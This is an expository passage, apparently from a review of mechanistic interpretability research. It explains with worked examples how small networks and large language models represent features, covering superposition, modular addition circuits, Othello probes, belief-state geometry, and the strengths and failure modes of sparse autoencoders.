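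We can also accept that several answers are equally good. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it lets us predict and control the network's behaviour, even if it isn't unique. Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation's success on one set of cases is a guide to other cases only if it rules out explanations that would fail there. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half used wording that could suggest more than the method had established, although they had to judge this partly from verbs such as "encodes", which people use loosely.

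They propose asking how precisely the format must be identified for a particular task. A linear classifier works equally well after any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the same linear boundaries remain available. Steering a model may require knowing only which group of dimensions carries a concept, without separating them. But editing one piece of knowledge without disturbing others requires identifying the individual features.

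The same approach shows which claims about the months are safe. An invertible linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse, but it can't flatten it into a line or spread it into the twelve separate directions of an on/off code. After the stretch, weighted sums can still compute the move forward three months. So a researcher who knows the vectors only up to an invertible linear map can tell the three formats apart. To say which months the network is most likely to confuse, she needs to know the vectors up to a rotation, because stretching changes the distances between months. If she knows them only up to an arbitrary curved map, she can't distinguish the circle from the line.

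## Small networks whose format could be worked out

A format can be much easier to find when the researcher fully understands the task and the network is small enough to examine completely. People worked this way long before large language models existed. Barez and colleagues mention Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 studied a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries a single vector forward. He tracked how the vector moved as the network read a sentence. In most recent cases, researchers have gone further and described the format precisely enough to test it.

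### Five features in two dimensions

Speech, music and singing shared two dimensions in an earlier example, but nothing there showed that training would produce such an arrangement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can. They made up the data themselves, so they knew what the features were. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually 0, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter vector and then rebuild it:

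h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of features, h is the short vector, and each column of W is one feature's direction. To read a feature, the network measures how far h extends along that feature's direction, adds a constant from b, and sets negative results to zero, a step called ReLU.

Suppose there are five features and h has two dimensions. If the features are active most of the time, the trained network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If all five are equally important and each is active only 5 per cent of the time, their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

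The pentagon works well when only one feature is active. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose only the first feature is active, at strength 1, and ignore b. The network outputs 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours, and 0 for the other two, because negative values are set to 0. The only errors are the two outputs of 0.31, which a slightly negative b can reduce. But if the first and third features are both active at strength 1, they largely cancel. The network then outputs 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the second feature, which is absent.

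How often that happens depends on how sparse the features are. When each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, about 20 per cent of inputs contain exactly one active feature and only 2 per cent contain more. When each is active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain two or more. In the sparse case, the pentagon's squared error averages about 0.02 per input, even without b, compared with about 0.05 for storing two features perfectly and guessing the average for the other three.

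The saving depends on setting negative readings to zero. Without that step, the −0.81 readings would count as errors too, and a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly between formats as the rarity and importance of their features change. With two features and one dimension, the best option jumps between keeping the first feature, keeping the second, and keeping both in opposite directions. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs under a wide range of conditions and triangles, tetrahedra or pentagons under others. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) explains Elhage and colleagues' measure of what share of a dimension each feature gets. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a corner of a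 pentagon scores 2/5.

The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. Features that tend to be active together get perpendicular directions if there is room, while features that never occur together often get opposite ones. If there is no room for both members of a correlated pair, the network stores roughly their sum and discards the difference. A researcher looking for two separate features would then find only one combined feature.

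Bau contrasts this explanation of why feature directions aren't perpendicular with one by Park, Choe and Veitch, who think researchers measure the angles in the wrong coordinates. They expect that if we first rescale the space using the vectors that a language model assigns to its output words, the directions for concepts that can vary independently should become perpendicular. Both explanations could apply to the same large model, since an invertible linear map can change the angle between two directions. But no such map can make five directions in a plane perpendicular to one another, so the pentagon is a case of crowding.

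Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry might be "too elegant to be true" of anything but their toy networks. Two-dimensional networks were difficult to train, so they trained each one several times and kept the best. They also generated unlimited data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network on limited data in a follow-up, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023). With few examples, the network gave directions to individual examples instead of the features. So the researchers couldn't assume that the network stored the features, even though they had chosen them.

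### Addition on several circles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113, or 17. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind most language models. It had an attention step, which moves information between tokens, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

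The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but got nearly all the others wrong. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network places each number on five circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n is at an angle of 360° × k × n ÷ 113, and the five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This is like the circle of months, except that each step covers many places. On circle 14, for example, 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 70 at 242.1 degrees. The network has to find the coordinates of the sum from those of the two numbers, and trigonometry supplies the rule:

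cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
= (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) = 0.786.

The matching rule for the sine gives 0.619. The point (0.786, 0.619) is at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 lies on that circle.

On each circle, the network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the computed sum. On circle 14, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998, because the eight steps from 17 to 25 make almost exactly one full turn. On circle 35, 25 scores −0.99. If the five circles count equally, 17 totals 5 and 25 totals only 1.4, so combining the circles clearly separates two answers that circle 14 alone barely distinguishes.

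The researchers tested this account by changing the network's activity. If the account is correct, only ten directions among the 512 neurons matter, a sine and a cosine for each circle. Keeping only those ten halved the network's loss, a measure of its error. Removing only those ten made the network do worse than random guessing. The predicted formula also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Replacing those scores with the formula's lowered the loss by even more, so the remaining 5 per cent seems to be noise rather than an overlooked part of the network's method.

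A sixth frequency was clearly present in the vectors for the input numbers, but the later parts of the network hardly used it. Someone who looked only at the input vectors would have counted it as part of the network's method.

Knowing the format also let the researchers watch it develop, by repeatedly measuring how well the network would do with only the five circles. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network went from recalling the correct answers for the training pairs to computing them by rotation. This happened before its accuracy on the unseen pairs had changed much.

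Later work found similar structure in other architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a small number of frequencies in recurrent networks, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how the frequencies arise during training in a plain two-layer network. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies that found circles. It contrasts these circles with the arrangement predicted by a well-known theory of classifiers, in which the 113 answers end up equally far apart in 112 dimensions, much like an on/off code.

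Other operations are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that networks trained on modular multiplication often have weights that are biased towards either sines or cosines instead of concentrating on a few frequencies. But the difference may partly come from listing the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, starting at 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. If a network places the numbers on a circle in that order, it can multiply by rotating, just as networks trained on modular addition add. A researcher looking for regular waves with the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3 would see a much messier pattern.

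### The clock and the pizza

The rule for adding angles requires the network to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention can do this because it multiplies quantities computed from the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this multiplication. They trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to combine the two numbers' vectors in equal parts. Both kinds learned the task perfectly and put the numbers on circles. The researchers concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the rule above, which they called the clock, and that the others used a different method, which they called the pizza.

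The pizza algorithm can be explained with the midpoints between pairs of hours on a clock face. For all pairs that add up to 4, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, near the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 4 also lies towards 2, but only halfway out from the centre. The hours 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, towards 8. Each other sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, treating the two sides of the centre alike. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons, so it never has to multiply one input by another.

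Unlike the clock, this method gives the same result for every pair of opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the face, although the sums are 8 and 10. The signal also gets weaker as two numbers get closer to being opposite. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

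Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to distinguish the methods. They also checked whether a small change to either number's vector had the same effect on the output, as it should if the network uses the pizza method.

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of changing either number | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Confidence independent of the distance between the numbers (0 = not at all, 1 = fully) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
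| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

For the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs when the researchers kept one circle at a time. The clock formula still explained about 75 per cent. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have accepted it as a good approximation.

In 2025 two papers argued that the methods are less different than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes one general strategy behind all of these networks, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and all of them together determine it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues compared the shapes formed by the values entering the first layer of neurons, before the ReLU step. If attention had already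 added the angles, as in the clock, all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle, whereas if the vectors had only been added, the pairs would fill a disc. The researchers found a disc in both kinds of network, including a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variance.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a different shape only when they fed the network the two numbers' vectors side by side instead of adding them. The values then formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which represents both angles separately in four dimensions. Adding the two halves of those four coordinates flattens the torus into the disc. They proved that if each neuron receives one wave for each number, the usual symmetry between the two numbers leads to either a disc or a torus. They concluded that the clock is possible in theory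 but doesn't arise naturally.

This is strong evidence about what reaches the neurons, and it casts doubt on the claim that attention performs the multiplication. It is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that the sine and cosine of the sum can be read after the neurons apply ReLU, since a network could compute those values from a disc. But a shared disc doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured such different outputs from the two networks, so the dispute doesn't seem fully settled.

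Both sides concentrated on networks with circles, but many networks don't have clear ones. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, 34 per cent of those with one layer met their strict test for circular vectors, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, though all of them gave the right answers. A general claim that networks add on circles would be wrong for many of these networks.

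### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained only on lists of moves, such as B5, to predict legal next moves. The main version, OthelloGPT, has eight layers and about 25 million weights, and was trained on 20 million games. The lists don't mention a board or include the colours of the discs, which may change many times during a game.

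The researchers trained probes to predict from the network's vectors whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well and linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network represented the board in a nonlinear format.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear probes worked if the researchers labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such probes were 90.8 per cent accurate at the first layer tested and 99.5 per cent accurate at the last. These labels also suit the game better, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours.

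A small calculation shows why the choice of labels made so much difference. Let the current player's discs be +1 and the opponent's −1, and let it be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is the product of the two numbers:

| Owner | Player to move | Product | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current player (+1) | Black (+1) | +1 | Black |
| Opponent (−1) | Black (+1) | −1 | White |
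| Current player (+1) | White (−1) | −1 | White |
| Opponent (−1) | White (−1) | +1 | Black |

A linear probe given these two numbers can get at most three of the four cases right, because a weighted sum can't reproduce a product. A nonlinear probe can get all four. Both results therefore described the same vectors accurately. The format looked nonlinear when the researchers took the content to be colour, and linear when they took it to be ownership.

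Ownership seems the better description because the network uses it to predict moves. When researchers added and subtracted the probe's directions to change what a square appeared to contain, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. The original study had also controlled the network through its nonlinear probe, but this edit is much simpler, so the method itself is less likely to be supplying the answer.

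Later studies confirmed and refined the result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retested the claim on several other language models, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for neurons that apply particular rules of the game to the board. Separate linear probes had been good enough to read and edit the board, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that they overlook part of the format. They treat the 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares, as unrelated. The paper shows that a tensor product representation can capture the structure these directions share. It treats squares as roles and their states as fillers, and combines a vector for the square with a vector for its state by multiplying each entry of one by each entry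 of the other. All 192 directions could then come from 64 square vectors and three state vectors.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the state of each square, but a network can often only estimate the information it needs. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied how networks represent this uncertainty.

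Suppose a hidden machine is in state A, B or C. In state A it prints the letter "a" 80 per cent of the time and "b" or "c" 10 per cent of the time each, and the other states favour their own letters in the same way. After each letter, it has a 5 per cent chance of moving to each of the other states. An observer who starts with no idea of the state and sees "a" should give A a probability of 80 per cent. After allowing for a possible move, the probabilities are 73 per cent for A and 13.5 per cent each for B and C. If the next letter is "b", they become about 37.5 per cent for A, 55.5 per cent for B and 7 per cent for C.

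Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot them as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. With any number of states, this shape is called a simplex. Each letter moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, warped copy of the triangle near one corner. The next letter makes copies of those copies. After many letters, the possible beliefs can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

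Shai and colleagues trained transformers on text from a process much like this one. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe after each sequence, then fitted a linear map from the network's vectors to those beliefs. The fractal appeared in the network's vectors after training. This is stronger evidence than a circle through twelve points, because the researchers derived an intricate shape beforehand and a linear map has little freedom to create it.

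In some cases, though, there is a simpler explanation. With the machine above, the probability of the letter "a" is 10 per cent plus 70 per cent of the probability of state A, so a network that holds accurate probabilities for the next letter also holds the beliefs, whether or not it uses them for anything else. To address this, Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. The network still represented those beliefs differently, but the researchers had to combine vectors from several layers to see the whole pattern.

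Later papers have examined how the network computes the pattern and whether it scales. An ideal observer updates its beliefs after each letter in turn, whereas attention processes earlier letters in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that the first layer therefore computes only an approximate version of the beliefs, with its own predictable shape, which later layers refine. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (Shai and colleagues, 2026) studied several hidden machines running at once. Five independent machines with three states each have 243 joint states, so a full belief would need 242 dimensions, but a separate triangle of beliefs for each machine takes only ten dimensions in total. The networks learned the separate triangles when the machines were independent. Early in training,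 they also tended to use separate triangles when the machines weren't quite independent, which made their predictions less accurate.

### Position stored as size

In all of these cases, a weighted sum can read the content once someone has found the right description of it. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception in recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest networks used much the same directions for a token at every position and indicated the position by magnitude, whereas a linear format would give each combination of token and position its own direction.

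For example, suppose a network stores two-letter words made of "a" and "b" using one number for each letter. To get the number for "a", it adds 1 if the first letter is "a" and 0.1 if the second letter is "a". Then "bb" is 0, "ba" is 0.1, "ab" is 1 and "aa" is 1.1. Someone who knows the scheme can read both letters. A threshold at 0.5 identifies the first letter, but no single threshold identifies the second, because words ending in "b" and "a" alternate along the number line. The number for "b" doesn't help, since it is always 1.1 minus the number for "a". To read the second letter, the network has to identify the first and subtract its contribution, a process Csordás and colleagues compared to peeling an onion.

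The researchers tested the format by learning a scaling factor for each position and using it to replace the token there with another. These interventions worked in the smallest networks, but ones that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position did not. Larger networks had linear formats. The smallest networks are a counterexample to the claim that networks always use separate directions, but the results suggest that networks may use magnitude mainly when they lack room for separate directions.

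### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks with almost identical outputs. Each network draws one picture, such as a skull. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour there, so the researchers could check its output at every pixel and draw a picture of what each neuron does.

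Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where, over many generations, visitors chose pictures they liked and the software produced variations of them. For comparison, the researchers trained networks to draw the same pictures by gradient descent, the usual training procedure. In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Changing weights in the network trained to draw the same skull mostly distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts.

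Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits one computation into unconnected pieces, for example by computing the two matching halves of a face separately, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could limit how well they generalise and keep learning.

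The pictures clearly show that networks with identical outputs can have different formats, but they are weaker evidence about gradient descent in general. A network trained on one skull gets no examples with the mouth open, so a weight that controls the mouth wouldn't help it fit the training data. The Picbreeder skull, by contrast, descended from a long line of different pictures, which may have favoured networks that were easy to vary. In the modular addition experiments, gradient descent replaced memorised answers with a very orderly format when the researchers also penalised large weights. Without that penalty or some similar pressure, the network didn't generalise. So the training data and the details of training probably matter at least as much as the choice of gradient descent.

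### How far the small cases carry over

One example is enough to show that something can happen. The pentagon shows that ordinary training can produce superposition, and the Othello network shows that a linear probe can fail because its labels are wrong. Both remain possible in a large model, however else it differs from these networks. It is much riskier to assume that a large model has the same format as a small one.

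In the toy models, features were usually independent, and the researchers controlled their number and importance. In a language model, nobody knows how many features there are, and many are correlated. Correlation alone could rearrange or merge directions in the toy networks, so we shouldn't expect to find feature directions arranged in neat pentagons in a large model. The more general prediction, that rare features will share dimensions, is safer because it depends on how much interference raises the loss, not on a particular shape.

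Size could affect the format in either direction. Csordás and colleagues' larger networks were more linear, but this may not hold for large language models. The format probably depends on how much room a network has relative to what it must store, and a language model must store far more than a few tokens. The results on modular addition are not reassuring either, since Zhong and colleagues' deeper networks were less likely to have circular vectors than their one-layer networks.

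The best-known small cases are probably among the tidiest. Elhage and colleagues sometimes trained a thousand networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyze one task with one mechanism, and they pointed out that larger models use many more mechanisms for harder tasks. But researchers have since found circles representing numbers in language models, so at least one format from the small networks also appears in large ones.

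Small networks are perhaps most useful for testing methods. If a method can't recover a format that researchers already know, they have little reason to trust it on an unknown one. In 2024, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on networks trained on chess and Othello. They scored each autoencoder by how well its entries captured the position on the board, which anyone can work out from the moves.

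## Automatic decomposition of large models into features

Researchers studying a language model have no known answer to check their findings against, such as the board position in chess or Othello. They have still applied sparse autoencoders to models with billions of weights, because the method needs no labels and can process as many vectors as a computer can handle. It produces a list of directions, sometimes millions of them. The main dispute is whether this list describes the network's own format or one that the method has imposed.

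### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, which researchers train together on a large collection of activation vectors from one place in the network. The encoder turns a vector into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero. Each entry in the list has its own direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the vector.

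For an activation vector x, the strength of entry i and the rebuilt vector x′ are

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), and x′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c.

Here wᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, ReLU again sets negative results to zero, dᵢ is the entry's direction (scaled to length 1), and bᵢ and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

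(squared distance between x and x′) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and the autoencoder has three entries, whose directions form a triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and all the constants are zero. For the vector (2, 0), the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1, so the strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals the original vector. If λ is 0.4, the loss is 0 for the reconstruction error plus 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for the strengths.

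But training can lower this loss by making the reconstruction slightly worse. If the first entry's constant is −0.2, its strength drops to 1.8 and the rebuilt vector is (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total of 0.76. So the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present, an effect called shrinkage.

The autoencoder in this example can also miss a feature when two are active. With the constants back at zero, the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 give the vector (1.5, 0.87). The weighted sums are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the autoencoder detects only the first feature.

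This method assumes that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions, and training only finds those directions. The sparsity penalty largely determines which ones it finds, because without it any mixture of the right directions could rebuild the vectors equally well. If the network uses some other format, the only sign from the autoencoder would be poor reconstruction, and sometimes it will reconstruct the vectors perfectly anyway.

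For example, suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder has more than enough entries to represent them. An entry that points straight at June can rebuild June with a strength of 1. Mixing the directions for May and July takes strengths of about 0.58 each, or 1.15 in total, so giving each month its own entry lowers the penalty. A researcher will then find twelve entries, each active for one month, and may well conclude that the network uses an on/off code. She would have to compare the entries' directions to notice that each is 30 degrees from the next. If the autoencoder had only four entries for the months, it would have to describe most months as mixtures.

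*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that when a quantity varies along a curve or surface (a manifold), a standard autoencoder can capture it only through a group of directions that together span the space containing it. No single entry then represents the quantity, and the list doesn't indicate which entries belong together.

### What each design assumes

Engineers have tried to fix faults such as shrinkage by changing the encoder. A JumpReLU encoder leaves strengths above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A TopK encoder keeps only the k largest strengths. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that the choice of encoder also determines which concepts an autoencoder can find.

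An entry in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept's vectors from all the others. In a TopK autoencoder, only the entries with the largest values stay active. Whether an entry is active therefore depends on the other entries, which allows its active region to have other shapes. But a TopK autoencoder uses the same number of entries for every vector, so it suits concepts that all need about the same number of dimensions.

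To test the first limitation, Hindupur and colleagues generated clusters of points in a plane, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster far from the centre from the rest, but not one near the centre. They scored each entry from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out one cluster without missing any of its points or including points from other clusters. The best ReLU and JumpReLU entries scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate and at most about 0.5 on one that it couldn't. A similar failure could occur in a real network that distinguishes contents by magnitude, as the smallest sequence-copying networks did.

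To test the second limitation, they used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. So any fixed k would be too small for some concepts or unnecessarily large for others.

Their own design, SpaDE, gives each entry a landmark point and sets the entry's strength by how close the vector is to that point. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In a vision model, its best entries perfectly identified a few of ten classes of picture, including French horns and petrol pumps. The comparison favours SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it to handle the two properties they were testing, and they don't claim it is the best design in general. They also studied concepts that exclude one another, whereas a sentence can be about several things at once. But the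 experiments show that two autoencoders can find different concepts in the same vectors because of how they were built. So if a concept is missing from one autoencoder's list, that is only weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early results with sparse autoencoders came from very small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, and on average fewer than 300 were active for each token.

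Many entries had a clear subject. One was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and less active on similar bridges and other monuments. Others responded to neuroscience, security flaws in code, or flattery. Some responded to the same subject in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders had been trained only on text. This is good evidence that those entries respond to a subject and not just a particular word.

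Changing the strength of an entry could also change what the model wrote. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) recounts an example in which a model was asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally suggested walking. When researchers set an entry for transport infrastructure to five times its usual maximum, the model recommended walking across the bridge.

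Templeton and colleagues chose which entries to discuss in detail partly by how easy they were to interpret. They warned against reading too much into the entries related to deception, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying. They had no direct measure of an autoencoder's quality, so they used the training loss instead, because they had found that autoencoders with a low loss tended to have interpretable entries.

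The larger autoencoders used their entries less efficiently. In the smallest, about 2 per cent of the entries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, 65 per cent were dead, which left about 12 million working entries out of 34 million. The largest was about eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many working entries (12 million compared with 2.7 million). Better training might have reduced the number of dead entries.

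### Random networks and random seeds

Nobody can read through millions of entries, so researchers usually have a language model describe them. The model reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a description. To score the description, a language model uses it to predict which tokens in other passages activate the entry. The score is high when these predictions are accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave each word a new random vector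 every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that even a random network produces related vectors each time it processes "coffee", as long as the word enters the network in the same form. An entry in the autoencoder can therefore detect the word and be accurately described as "mentions of coffee", even though the real pattern it has found comes from the text and not from training.

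Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, entries at every depth mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that description scores differed between trained and random weights, and autoencoders recovered far more structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones. So the result discredits the average score as proof of learned features, but doesn't show that the features are artefacts. Random weights would be unlikely to produce an entry that responds to the same subject in English, Japanese and photographs.

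Autoencoders also start from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much these starting numbers matter in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 entries each on the same vectors from a small Pythia model, in the same order. They paired each entry in one autoencoder with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its weights and its directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For a larger autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, the figure was 30 per cent.

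Many of the unshared entries were still interpretable. One, which had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Across nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the entries in each appeared in none of the others.

This might only mean that the network has a very long list of features and that each autoencoder finds some of them. We might then expect larger autoencoders to cover more of the list and so agree more often, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. The explanation could still be right if larger autoencoders use their extra entries for rare features, of which there may be an enormous number. But Paulo and Belrose offer a simpler reading, that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the vectors rather than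 the one true list of features.

How much autoencoders disagree depends on their design. Earlier studies using ReLU autoencoders with fewer entries had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU designs are more stable than TopK. Longer training also increased the overlap. Barez and colleagues add that common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Agreement alone doesn't show that the features are correct, though, since two autoencoders that make the same wrong assumption may also agree.

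### Splitting, absorption and the part left over

Another difficulty is that the size of the autoencoder affects how finely it divides a subject. The smallest of the three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting. A larger autoencoder may reveal finer detail, but then it is unclear which size shows the network's own units. Paulo and Belrose mention that researchers have also trained a second autoencoder on the directions from a first one and broken them down further.

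The sparsity penalty can also make an entry less reliable than its description suggests. Suppose a network has a direction (1, 0) for words that start with S and a direction (0, 1) for the word "short". The vector for "sand" is (1, 0), and the vector for "short", which has both features, is (1, 1). An autoencoder that used these directions would describe "short" with two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. But it could change the second direction to (0.71, 0.71) and describe "short" with that entry alone, at strength 1.41, leaving the entry for words that start with S at 0. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is smaller.

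The entry for words that start with S is now inactive on "short", because the more specific entry has absorbed it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature implies a general one, increasing absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect, provided that the specific feature sometimes occurs. As a detector, the general entry would work on most words but fail on exceptions that its user had no reason to expect. A linear probe for words that start with S can expose these gaps, but only if the user already knows what to look for.

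The same penalty can also lead a large autoencoder to learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for colour and three for shape. Six entries would describe this correctly, but using one "red circle" entry in place of separate "red" and "circle" entries lowers the penalty, so an autoencoder with enough entries may learn the nine combinations instead. The resulting list is longer and its entries are more specific, but it no longer shows that the network represents a coloured shape by adding a colour to a shape.

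Autoencoders also leave part of each vector unexplained. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. Two results from 2024 suggest that the rest isn't just noise and that the network uses some of it. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict a large part of the error from the original vector. Wes Gurnee found that replacing a vector with its reconstruction changed a model's predictions more than a random error of the same size did.

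The errors add up when researchers replace more of the network. Barez and colleagues discuss cross-layer transcoders, a related method that uses sparse features to rebuild the outputs of a model's neuron layers. When researchers replaced all of those outputs in an 18-layer model, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. They could reproduce the original activations exactly on a given prompt only by adding back the errors and reusing some quantities from the original model.

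### A coffee feature that responds to coffins

Ronge and colleagues tested whether features behave as their descriptions suggest, using public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They first reproduced the basic results. An entry in layer 18 responded to mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

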